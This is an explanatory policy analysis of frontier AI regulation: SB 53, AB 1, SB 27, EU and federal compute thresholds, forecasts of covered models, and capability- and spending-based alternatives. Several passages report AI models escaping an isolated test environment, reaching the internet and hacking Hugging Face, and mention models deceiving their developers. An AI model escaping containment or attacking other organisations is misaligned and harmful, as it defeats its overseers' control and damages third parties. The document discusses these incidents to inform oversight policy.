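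The penalties differ more than the deadlines. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum European fine is $600 million. An American state would have to prove hundreds of separate violations to reach that sum. The European Commission has been able to impose its fines since August 2026.

### The first year of SB 53

In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their isolated test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. The following month, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. She cites Politico's finding that the state's disclosure rules did not cover the incident. OpenAI revealed it voluntarily, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within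 days.

OpenAI wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for potential serious incidents. It proposed defining these incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This definition would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face but not the bank's mistake, and it might not cover an attack that destroyed data without exposing any.

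SB 53 may have covered the Hugging Face attack, although Politico's account suggests otherwise. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), a page about her bill to amend SB 53, describes it as unclear whether any of the past year's incidents met the reporting threshold. An unsupervised cyberattack is one of the three kinds of conduct in the statute's definition of catastrophic risk, but the harm has to reach 50 casualties or $1 billion. Deception can be reportable without any harm, but the model must have deceived its own developer in a way that demonstrated increased catastrophic risk. Lawyers could argue about whether breaking out of a test environment meets that description.

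Bauer-Kahan concludes that much of what the public knows about recent losses of control comes from voluntary disclosure. She is promoting a replacement for the current rules, so she has a reason to stress their failures. But OpenAI's request supports her point, because the company asked for a duty that would have applied to its own conduct. The first official summary of incident reports is due in January 2027. Until then, outsiders cannot tell how many reports the Office of Emergency Services has received, if any.

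The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published a more favourable assessment, *Trust but Verify*, in November 2026. In it, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma", because acting early may entrench bad rules and waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. They see SB 53 mainly as a way to gather evidence. Companies design their own safeguards and disclose the reasoning behind them, and government bodies check their claims. The idea comes from the governor's working group report, which Singer helped to write.

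Singer and colleagues regard the law as a first step. They say its success will depend on several early choices, including which companies it covers, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials sort information about incidents. They also think California needs more capacity to evaluate models and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. By the time of publication, several contributors had joined organisations with a stake in the law, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the Office of Emergency Services. The group therefore knows unusually well how the law operates, but it is not a detached observer.

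### California's next proposals

On 18 November 2026, the state government published its own recommendations. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards instead of leaving them to companies, require independent testing during training, development and deployment, and expand incident reporting. It could order a model's immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The recommendations are not law, but Newsom had recently signed two related bills, one creating a framework for organisations that independently verify AI systems and the other a state registry of AI auditors.

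On 7 December, lawmakers introduced two bills that would put much of this into effect. Bauer-Kahan's AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would amend SB 53 to expand the definition of a critical safety incident to include the summer's losses of control. It would also shorten the reporting deadline from 15 days to 24 hours, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk. Developers would have to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk before using it internally, as well as before releasing it. The state would assign evaluators to work inside large frontier developers, which the bill would define by research spending instead of revenue. The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or make a company disclose information about one.

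According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary by a supporter of the bill, AB 1 would also lower the compute threshold to 10^25 operations, the same as the European threshold. The 400-billion-parameter model in the first section's table, which took 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train, would then count as a frontier model in California. The change would bring in smaller models, but AB 1 would still apply only to companies that train the most advanced models, although the governor's November announcement referred to standards for "all AI companies". A bank or hospital that uses such a model would still have nothing to report under the bill.

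The second bill is State Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. It would require large frontier developers to publish a new monthly report on how they had divided their computing resources between reducing risk, research and development, and serving customers, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. Independent checkers would verify the figures. The reports would support much heavier regulation than SB 53, because the state would also cap the computing power that companies could use to build more capable systems. Mowshowitz, who endorses this bill too, acknowledges that it could seriously slow progress in AI capabilities and expects very good objections to its main provisions.

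Attorney General Rob Bonta is a sponsor of both bills. The legislature will begin considering the new proposals in earnest on 4 January 2027 (White 2026, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*), and their terms could change considerably before any vote.

### The federal framework and bills

No federal law requires frontier developers to file regular reports on their models. Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, calls for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly states that it does not impose a licensing requirement.

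Unlike a training-compute threshold, the benchmarks are classified, so a developer cannot calculate in advance whether its model is covered. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Secrecy may make sense if the tests concern weapons or hacking, since publishing them could help an attacker or let a developer train its model to avoid the label. But it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the government treats companies alike.

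The arrangement may also be less voluntary than it appears. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, then allowed them back on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as licensing in practice. No statute sets out what a company must submit, but a company might reasonably share a model early to avoid an order to withdraw it later.

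Congress has not settled the matter. Pending bills such as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 and would then have to be reintroduced. A bipartisan group has also circulated a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, but no one has formally introduced it. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that it would create a federal framework and, for three years after enactment, override state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. If Congress passed it in that form, it could displace parts of SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law, as well as the new California bills.

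## Why only a handful of companies are covered

When the Commerce Department proposed its quarterly reports in September 2024, it estimated in the Federal Register that "between zero and 15" companies were above its thresholds. The estimate included owners of large computing clusters as well as developers. Zero was plausible because few if any existing models had passed the compute threshold. The department described the companies in this range as well-resourced technology firms.

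California publishes no list of the developers that SB 53 covers. The think tank Brookings writes of "only a handful of actors". New York's public list of large frontier developers should give a firmer number from 2027. For now, the best evidence comes from counts of models. Models are easier to count than companies, but their number doesn't directly show how many companies are covered.

### Models and their developers

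In mid-2025, Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, listed 33 publicly disclosed models that it believed had taken at least 10^25 operations to train. Only 12 developers made these models. OpenAI had eight, Google six and Anthropic five, together more than half the list.

Epoch AI estimated that only two of the 33 models exceeded 10^26, the threshold in California and New York. They were xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. The Claude Opus 4 estimate was speculative, with a likely range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. Epoch AI judged eight other models to be above 10^25 but gave no figures for them, so more than two could have exceeded 10^26. It also listed 22 models as probably, but not certainly, below 10^25.

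The uncertainty arises because many developers no longer publish the details needed to calculate a model's compute. In those cases, Epoch AI estimates it from the model's scores on standard tests. When Epoch AI tried this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For the Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B, the estimate was 1.5 × 10^25 operations and the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, so the method wrongly put the model above the European threshold.

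*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) starts from about 30 public models above 10^25 and two above 10^26 in April 2025, and forecasts the totals to the end of 2028. The table gives the median forecasts, with 90 percent intervals in brackets.

| End of year | Models above 10^25 | Models above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
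| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

The forecast starts with all the computing power used for AI and assumes that it will grow about 4.1-fold a year. It assumes that 40 percent of this compute will go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. It then divides the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. The results come from 1,000 runs of the simulation with varying assumptions.

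The intervals contained every count observed from 2020 to 2023. Kumar and Manning consider this substantial evidence for the forecast, but they had fitted the model to data that included those years, so matching those counts was easier than predicting future ones.

The limited later figures are consistent with the forecast. Epoch AI had found 24 models above 10^25 at the end of 2024 and 33 by the middle of 2025. That pace would have led to about 42 by the end of the year, close to the median of 45. For the higher threshold, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about ten models by the start of 2026 and 30 by the start of 2027, slightly more than Kumar and Manning's seven and 24. Both projections rely on Epoch AI's database of notable models, so they are not independent. Epoch AI's range for the start of 2027 ran from about ten models if investment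 disappointed to 80 if it boomed.

Data on training compute has become scarcer since then. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, a 2025 model, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Companies may have trained larger models without disclosing enough for anyone to estimate the compute.

None of these totals is a count of regulated models. They include models offered only in China, which European and American rules would not cover, and video generators that may not count as general-purpose. They leave out most modified versions of existing models. The number of companies is also hard to infer from these totals, because one laboratory may release several large models in a year.

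### The cost of training

Clark estimates that a training run of 10^26 operations would cost $104 million, more than twice the $47 million annual revenue of the largest business that Commerce treated as small. A company would also need enough chips, and on Clark's assumptions 10,000 of Nvidia's H100s would take about 145 days to complete the run. Researchers, data and the smaller experiments that come before a large run would add to the cost.

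Frontier companies operate on a much larger scale. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A training run at Clark's price would use about 1 percent of that quarter's spending. A hospital or lender has little reason to spend even that much, because it can pay for access to a model someone else has trained.

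### A threshold close to the largest models

The number is small because the thresholds are high, as well as because of cost. The American and European thresholds both began at or above the frontier, so they covered few models from the start. A threshold of 10^23 operations would have covered at least 324 models that Epoch AI knew of by May 2025.

Kumar and Manning's forecast helps to explain why a threshold near the frontier covers so few. In the historical data, models ten times as large received about ten times as much compute in total. Each tenfold range of sizes therefore contained roughly the same number of models. Suppose the largest run of the year uses a share *s* of all the compute spent on training released models. Dividing the compute spent at each size by that size, and adding up the results, gives a simplified version of their model:

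new models within a factor of ten of the largest ≈ ln(10) / *s* ≈ 2.3 / *s*

The middle of their range for *s* is about 16 percent, which gives between 14 and 15 models a year. The full simulation gives annual medians of 14 to 16 from 2025 to 2028, with a 90 percent interval of roughly 6 to 35.

The formula does not include total spending, so the number of models above the threshold would stay about the same if every developer used five times as much compute next year. The largest model would be five times as large, and a threshold set at a tenth of its size would rise by the same factor. The number would change only if the largest run accounted for a bigger or smaller share of the total, for instance because more companies could afford to compete at the top.

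### Revenue and the type of model

California's revenue test narrows the group further, but only for the heavier duties. The $500 million condition probably exempts few companies at present, because most of those that can pay for a training run of 10^26 operations have large revenues or belong to a group that does. It will matter more as such runs become cheaper. In the statute's findings (AGORA's copy), the legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may require further legislation.

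The law covers only foundation models, which excludes specialised systems such as software that only reads X-rays. This exclusion hardly changes the count at this scale. Epoch AI searched for models above 10^25 operations in biology, audio generation and game-playing and found none. Its only candidates outside language were three video generators: OpenAI's Sora and two versions of Google's Veo. Without the word "foundation", the law would almost certainly still exclude X-ray software, because such software would fall below the compute threshold.

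SB 53 also excludes a large developer's smaller models. The California Assembly committee's analysis lists the exclusion of foundation models below the compute threshold among the changes of September 2025. If a covered company sells a bank one of these smaller models, SB 53 requires no transparency report for it.

### Four companies under SB 53

The following companies are hypothetical. Each offers a capable language model to customers in California.

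| Company | Compute it used itself | Revenue last year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | 3 × 10^26 | $80 billion | Large frontier developer, with all duties |
| Start-up | 1.2 × 10^26 | $300 million | Frontier developer, with lighter duties |
| Foreign laboratory | 4 × 10^25 | $1 billion | Not covered |
| Fine-tuning company | 10^24, added to the start-up's model | $2 billion | Not covered |

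The cloud company passes both tests. It passes the revenue test even if its AI business earns little, because the law counts the gross revenue of the company and its affiliates from all sources.

The start-up passes only the compute test, so it must produce transparency and incident reports but doesn't have to publish a framework. But if its revenue reaches $600 million in 2027, it will become a large frontier developer at the start of 2028. If the cloud company buys it, their combined revenue will be far above the limit.

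The foreign laboratory falls outside SB 53 because it used too little training compute, not because of its location. Its model might outperform the start-up's, but SB 53 contains no test of ability. GLM-4-Plus, from the Chinese laboratory now called Z.ai, is a real example. Epoch AI estimated that training it took 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold and below California's.

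The last company is the hardest case, and it depends on two definitions that the California Department of Technology reproduces from the statute. Under the first, the computing power counted for a model includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification. The modified model's total is therefore 1.21 × 10^26 operations, which makes it a frontier model. Under the second, a frontier developer is a person who has trained or started to train a frontier model and who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. The fine-tuning company has used 10^24 operations, 1 percent of the required amount, so it is not a frontier developer.

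A laboratory that keeps training its own model, however, must count the later computation too. If its original run takes 9 × 10^25 operations and it later adds 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the law covers the laboratory, even if it calls the second stage a separate project.

Now suppose one company performs the first stage and releases the model openly, and an unrelated company performs the second. The finished model is again above the threshold. On a plain reading of the definitions, however, neither company is a frontier developer, because neither has used 10^26 operations itself. This gap matters little while most companies fine-tune with small amounts of compute, but it could matter more if companies begin to use large amounts to train openly released models further.

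### Staying just below the line

According to Brookings, some observers worry that companies will stop just short of 10^26 operations or arrange their business to stay under $500 million in revenue. Any sharp threshold creates this incentive, but a company would have to give up something valuable to avoid a modest amount of work.

Commerce estimated that its federal reports would take 5,000 hours a year for all companies together, or about 333 hours each for 15 companies. Even at $300 an hour, each company would pay about $100,000, a thousandth of Clark's figure for the cost of the training run. The burden under SB 53 is greater, because it requires more than the federal proposal did and a public framework can expose a company to penalties and criticism. Still, a leading laboratory would accept a weaker model only to avoid a very large burden.

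SB 53 also blocks the simplest ways to avoid its thresholds. A company cannot reduce the revenue that counts by splitting into subsidiaries, because affiliates are counted together, and dividing a training run into stages does not lower its total compute.

A company may use less compute for reasons unrelated to regulation. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less compute for pretraining (the first and usually largest stage of training) than GPT-4.5 did, according to an Epoch AI estimate in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, believes GPT-4.5 disappointed OpenAI because a smaller model from Anthropic was better at coding. GPT-5 was released in the summer of 2025, before California's legislature passed SB 53. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 used only 6.4 × 10^25 operations, so OpenAI did not need to make its successor smaller to stay below 10^26.

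A cluster of models just under a threshold would be direct evidence of avoidance. Epoch AI's list contains six models between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just above the European threshold, and their developers could have stayed under it with slightly shorter training runs. This is only weak evidence against avoidance, because all six appeared before the European duties began in August 2025. Outsiders would also struggle to see a cluster, because their estimates are off by an average factor of 2.2 and could not reliably distinguish a model at 9 × 10^25 operations from one at 1.5 × 10^26.

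A company close to the threshold could exploit this difficulty by choosing the most favourable way to count its computing operations, and an outsider would struggle to prove it wrong. This seems a more practical worry than companies deliberately limiting their training to stay below the threshold. The revenue test is less open to selective counting, because companies already keep accounts for tax authorities and investors.

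### More models each year

A fixed threshold covers more models as the compute used for leading models grows. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, leading models use ten times as much compute as those of about 17 months earlier.

The simplified formula also works for a fixed threshold if you replace the 10 with the ratio of the largest model to the threshold. About 15 new models pass the threshold each year when the largest model is ten times the threshold, and about 29 when it is a hundred times the threshold. This is why Kumar and Manning's total accelerates. Their medians imply 22 new models above 10^25 in 2025, 32 in 2026, 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028.

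Falling prices allow more companies to afford a training run at the thresholds. Epoch AI finds that the computing performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023. If training costs fall at the same rate, the run at the American threshold that Clark estimated at $104 million in early 2024 would cost about $47 million two years later. By the end of 2029 it would cost about $10 million, which is what he estimated for a run at the European threshold. Leading companies meanwhile spend more each year because they train much larger models. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year.

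The number of companies should rise more slowly than the number of models. Epoch AI's list had nearly three models per developer. At the same ratio, the 81 models forecast to exceed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028 would come from about 30 developers. The actual number will probably be lower, because the established laboratories will keep adding models. Some of the newcomers would also have too little revenue for California's heavier duties to apply to them.

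In Epoch AI's conservative projection, investment levels off after the data centres now under construction are finished, and 61 models pass 10^26 FLOP by 2030, compared with 235 in the median projection. In either case, the newly covered organisations will be those that train very large models, not those that only use them.

### The Department of Technology's review

The Department of Technology's first annual recommendations, due by 1 January 2027, will cover the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department took public comments until the end of May 2026.

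SB 53 instructs the California Department of Technology that the first two definitions should apply to models and developers "at the frontier", and the third to "well-resourced" developers. This wording favours raising the compute threshold as the frontier advances. The department must also consider comments from academics, industry, the open-source community and government, as well as thresholds in federal law and international standards. If a federal law or regulation adopts a definition, the department must follow it as far as SB 53's purposes allow.

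The remaining criteria concern how well a definition works in practice. Developers should be able to tell early, preferably before training, whether the law will cover them. The test should be simple, and people outside the company should be able to check the result. A fixed compute threshold is simple and tells developers early whether they are covered, but it is hard to check from outside because outsiders often have to guess a model's compute from its test scores.

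When a threshold is tied to the largest existing model, developers may not know what it is, because they may not know how much compute their competitors have used. Kumar and Manning describe a partial remedy in which the regulator sets the threshold at the start of each three-month period and applies it to models trained during that period. A developer would then know the threshold when it began a short training run, but a longer run could continue into a period with a different one. The regulator would also need reliable information about the largest model, which its developer may not have disclosed.

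Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* leaves open whether the legislature will accept the department's recommendations. Lawmakers will also consider AB 1, which would lower the compute threshold to 10^25, while the statute's wording points towards raising it. On Epoch AI's list from mid-2025, a threshold of 10^25 would have covered 33 models from 12 developers, instead of two models from two developers.

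## Compute, capability, spending and number of users as triggers

A legislature that dislikes compute thresholds has to measure something else. Bommasani and colleagues sort the possible measures into four kinds:

- properties of the developer, such as its revenue or number of employees;
- the cost of building the model, in money, data, energy or training compute;
- properties of the finished model, such as how well it finds security flaws in software;
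- impact, meaning how many people or businesses use the model and what they use it for.

They recommend choosing a trigger that fits the law's purpose. A law meant to spare start-ups from paperwork can use revenue or headcount. One meant to prevent misuse should test for dangerous abilities, much as American law limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million, regardless of who made them. A law meant to address widespread disruption or unfair decisions should consider how people use the model.

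A measure that fits the purpose may still be impractical. Bommasani and colleagues ask when the quantity becomes known, how hard it is to measure and whether outsiders can verify it. How easily a company can manipulate it also matters.

| Trigger | Known before training? | Can outsiders check it? | How a company could avoid it | What it tracks best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue or headcount | Yes | Yes, from company records | Split into several companies | Ability to bear the paperwork |
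| AI research spending | Yes, from last year's accounts | Partly, because firms classify their own spending | Relabel or outsource research | Work on advanced AI |
| Training compute | Yes, as an estimate | Partly, with help from cloud companies | Learn from a larger model, or spend compute after training | General ability, roughly |
| Capability tests | No | Yes, with access to the model | Avoid testing, or train the model to score low | Dangerous abilities |
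| Number of users | No | Partly | Release the model openly and keep no count | Reach of a fault |
| Consequential decisions | No | Partly, with help from deployers | Claim that the software only advises | Harm to the people affected |

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler link training compute to risk in three steps. More compute usually reduces a model's "loss", a measure of its errors in predicting text. A model with a lower loss is usually more capable. A more capable model usually poses greater risk, because it can do more damage if misused and because people rely on it for more important work.

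None of these links is tight. Suppose each had a correlation of 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match, and the errors at each step were unrelated. The correlation between compute and risk would then be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5. These figures are illustrative, but Heim and Koessler themselves call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

Supporters of compute thresholds defend them mainly on practical grounds. Compute is a single number that stays meaningful for longer than most test scores. Developers have to budget for it before training, and cloud companies can confirm how much a customer used without seeing the model's design or data. A developer could lower a model's score on one test without making the model much weaker, but training with less compute generally makes a model less capable. Using more compute is also more expensive, so a high threshold exempts most small firms.

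Heim and Koessler want compute to serve only as a first filter because they think cruder measures should trigger less burdensome and less final duties. The US Environmental Protection Agency assesses ecological risks in a similar way. It first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and carries out a full assessment only if it does.

Although they defend compute thresholds, they argue that most AI rules should not depend on compute. For discrimination in hiring, education and public services, they recommend rules based on how an organisation uses AI.

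### The objections to compute

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) called the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her main evidence was that small models were overtaking large ones. On a public leaderboard of open models, the average score of the best models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from 39 to 77 percent in two years. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat BLOOM, which has 176 billion.

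This evidence is weaker than it looks because Hooker sorted the models by parameters, and a small model trained on a lot of text can use more compute than its size suggests. The small models were also far below any legal threshold, since an 8-billion-parameter model would need about 208 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 operations. Still, the leaderboard shows that the compute needed for a given score falls quickly, which is a serious problem for a fixed threshold.

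Some of her other objections do not depend on this trend. Two models can use the same compute even if only one was trained to refuse dangerous requests. Models that cover many languages tend to need more compute, so a threshold may penalise developers for serving more people. A product may also combine several models, each below the threshold, and in 2024 no rule specified whether to add their compute together.

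Biden's lower threshold for biological models was especially easy to avoid. A developer could keep biological sequences just under half of its training data and face only the general threshold, which was a thousand times higher. Hooker gave Galactica-120B as an example of a model that might fall outside the lower threshold this way, since it had biological abilities but was trained mostly on other kinds of data.

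Hooker proposed a threshold that moves with each year's models, such as a chosen percentile, and an index that combines several measures of risk. An index would be harder to manipulate than a single number, but someone would have to choose the measures and their weights, and a developer might not be able to calculate a model's score before training it.

In its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule*, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, made a similar case against the quarterly reports that Commerce proposed in 2024. It wanted thresholds based on performance, because a model that used less compute could be both better and more dangerous. It also warned that open-source projects often have no clear owner who could report on a model's weights. Its comments on compute and risk cite Hooker's essay, so they add little independent evidence.

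Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's essay neglects what compute thresholds are for. If the threshold is only a first filter, it does not matter much that it catches some harmless models, because closer study will clear them. This answers only half of the objection, since dangerous models that fall below the threshold never get that closer study. Heim and Koessler rely on other laws to deal with some of those models.

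### Newer ways to make a model more capable

When European legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90 to 99 percent of a model's training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, a 2025 article written with policy staff at Google DeepMind. Developers have since relied more on other methods, three of which weaken the link between training compute and ability.

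In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 3 percent of the training compute. A compute threshold usually counts only the student's training, although much of what the student learns comes from the compute used to train the teacher. Meta used distillation to train the smaller Llama 4 models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists distillation among the ways to keep a capable model below a threshold.

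Developers also use reinforcement learning after pre-training to teach models to reason through problems. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model probably built on it. GPT-4o scored 48 percent on a test of graduate-level science questions and 50 percent on hard mathematics problems, while o1 scored 77 and 95 percent. Epoch AI thinks the extra training probably used less than 10 percent as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. But o1 also takes longer to answer, so the training does not explain the whole gain.

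Both the European and Californian totals include this later training. But they count every operation equally, and an operation used to train reasoning may add much more ability than one used for further pre-training.

A user can also get better answers by spending more compute when the model runs, for instance by letting it reason for longer or choosing the best of many attempts. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, found that the main compute thresholds attach no duty to this. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a combined measure of roughly this form:

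capability score = *a* × log(training compute) + *b* × log(running compute)

The weights *a* and *b* express how much each type of compute matters. If they were equal, multiplying the compute per answer by ten would raise the score as much as multiplying the training compute by ten. The score better describes how current models work, but it would be an awkward legal test because the user often chooses how long a model runs. The same model could be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another, and the developer would not know before training whether the model would exceed it.

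Tools can also make a model more capable without further training. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, makes a model much better at programming by giving it access to files, databases and other software. Sexton notes that rules for models do not cover such systems.

Epoch AI and its co-writers still see a use for compute thresholds. They expect the most advanced abilities to keep appearing in the models that use the most compute, and think a threshold can show which models deserve scrutiny even if it predicts their abilities poorly. Google DeepMind develops models that these thresholds cover, so its staff have an interest in the debate, but the article recommends improving and supplementing compute measures rather than simply dropping them.

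### DeepSeek-V3

The Chinese company DeepSeek released a model in December 2024 that puts these arguments to the test. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

DeepSeek-V3's training compute was a third of the European threshold and about a thirtieth of the Californian one. The largest Llama 3 model used nearly 12 times as much compute. Yet DeepSeek reported that V3 outperformed other open models and was comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

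The hardware figures support this estimate. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 for the Chinese market. Clark's assumptions for the H100 imply about 8 × 10^14 operations a second per chip in practice. At that rate, the total would be about 8 × 10^24 operations, below 10^25. So a regulator with access to the chip records could have confirmed that V3 was below both thresholds.

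Post-training, in which DeepSeek distilled reasoning ability from one of its R1 models into V3, took only 5,000 of those chip-hours, or 0.2 percent. The chip-hours exclude earlier research and experiments. Even so, V3 would have crossed the European threshold only if the work that the law counts but the chip-hours leave out had used twice as much compute as V3's own training.

DeepSeek also used V3's base model to make R1-Zero, a reasoning model. During reinforcement learning, R1-Zero's score on a difficult mathematics competition rose from 10 to 71 percent. Epoch AI estimates that this stage used a fifth as much compute as pre-training the base model, which brings the total to about 3.9 × 10^24 operations. R1-Zero is therefore also below both thresholds.

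Whether this is a failure depends on the purpose of the threshold. V3 matched models that American companies had released months earlier. A government that wants early notice of the first model with a new ability can still expect to find it among the largest training runs. But a compute threshold won't identify every model with that ability, because it will miss later ones trained with less compute.

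DeepSeek's next generation is much closer to the European threshold. DeepSeek reports that V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters, and The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* reports 33 trillion training tokens. Pre-training therefore took about 9.7 × 10^24 operations by the formula, 3 percent short of 10^25. DeepSeek then trained separate expert models for different subjects and distilled them into one. If these steps used more than about 3 percent as much compute as pre-training, V4-Pro is above the threshold.

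V4-Pro would still have only about a tenth of the compute that California requires for a model to count as frontier. Sexton's list of frontier models includes DeepSeek V4, so a model commonly called frontier can fall well below California's legal threshold.

### Thresholds based on what a model can do

A capability threshold avoids this mismatch because it is based on tests of the model itself. Leading developers already use such thresholds in safety frameworks like the one SB 53 requires. The company chooses an ability it considers dangerous, such as giving a non-expert serious help with a biological weapon. It then decides which test results would indicate that ability and which safeguards it would need. If a model reaches the threshold, the company is supposed to have those safeguards in place before it continues developing the model or releases it.

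In these frameworks, a capability threshold determines how a company treats its model, not whether the company needs a framework. California uses compute and revenue to decide that.

Timing is the main obstacle to using test results for both purposes. Suppose a company trains a model from January to April and tests it in May. If the law's duties begin with a bad result in May, they come too late to make the company report its plans or protect the model from theft during training. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that dangerous tendencies such as deceiving the developer are likely to arise during training, when they are hardest to measure. Waiting for release would be even worse, because models can do harm before then. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in internal testing.

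A law could require developers to test their models' capabilities at several points during training. But unless every developer has to test every model, a capability threshold also needs a simpler threshold, such as compute or spending, to determine which developers must test. The Center for Data Innovation did not address this problem when it asked the Commerce Department to use performance instead of compute as the trigger.

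Ball and Ramakrishnan also worry that if finding a dangerous ability brings a company under regulation, the company has a reason not to look for one. The public now depends heavily on AI companies to discover such abilities. Government testing reduces the problem, and secret tests like those under Executive Order 14409 are harder to prepare for. But the government needs access to the model and people able to test it.

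Unlike California and New York, the European Union can also classify individual models that fall below its compute threshold. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel. It can consider test results, the cost and duration of training, and energy use, among other criteria.

The EU AI Act allows classification based on indicators and benchmarks as well as compute, which makes it harder to escape European duties through distillation. A company could train a large teacher model and then a nearly equal student with fewer than 10^25 operations, but Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* doubts that this would work, because the student could still be classified on those other grounds. In principle, the Commission could have classified DeepSeek-V3 in the same way.

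But a decision of this kind usually comes after the model exists. DeepSeek published V3's weights for anyone to download, and classifying the model later would not recall the copies people had already downloaded. Developers also cannot be sure in advance whether the Commission will choose their model.

DeepSeek's success also created pressure to change the compute threshold. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported in 2025 that European policymakers were considering a change. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026, experts and national governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so.

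### Research spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the threshold to the company instead of the model. Their sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They present the figure as an illustration, and a legislature could choose a different amount or count only spending on compute.

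Ball and Ramakrishnan think an AI developer is more like a bank than a drug maker. American law regulates drugs largely one product at a time, because a drug does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. A bank's products change constantly, and a failure in its internal processes can suddenly make a safe product risky, which is why many rules apply to the bank as a whole.

A rule about individual models could miss some dangers. A company might fail to protect a valuable training method from foreign spies, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might run hundreds of small models that work together, each below the compute threshold. Two models could also be more dangerous together than separately, for instance if one is a highly capable agent and the other contains secret details about biological threats.

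A company-wide rule also avoids arguments about what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust their models and combine them with other software. Covered companies could report at regular intervals on any important abilities or dangerous tendencies they had found, instead of reporting whenever they release a "new" model.

One objection is that a company could evade a threshold by dividing its research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have tests for companies under common control, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few leading firms.

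The more serious objection is that a spending test would miss dangerous models from developers that spend less. Bommasani and colleagues warn against general measures of company size for this reason, citing DeepSeek. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at $5.6 million, so $1 billion would pay for about 180 such runs. The $5.6 million leaves out research, staff and failed experiments, but a company could still build a strong model for far less than $1 billion a year. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that entity-based regulation might not be enough if dangerous abilities spread widely, and that they do not have a very good answer for models behind the frontier.

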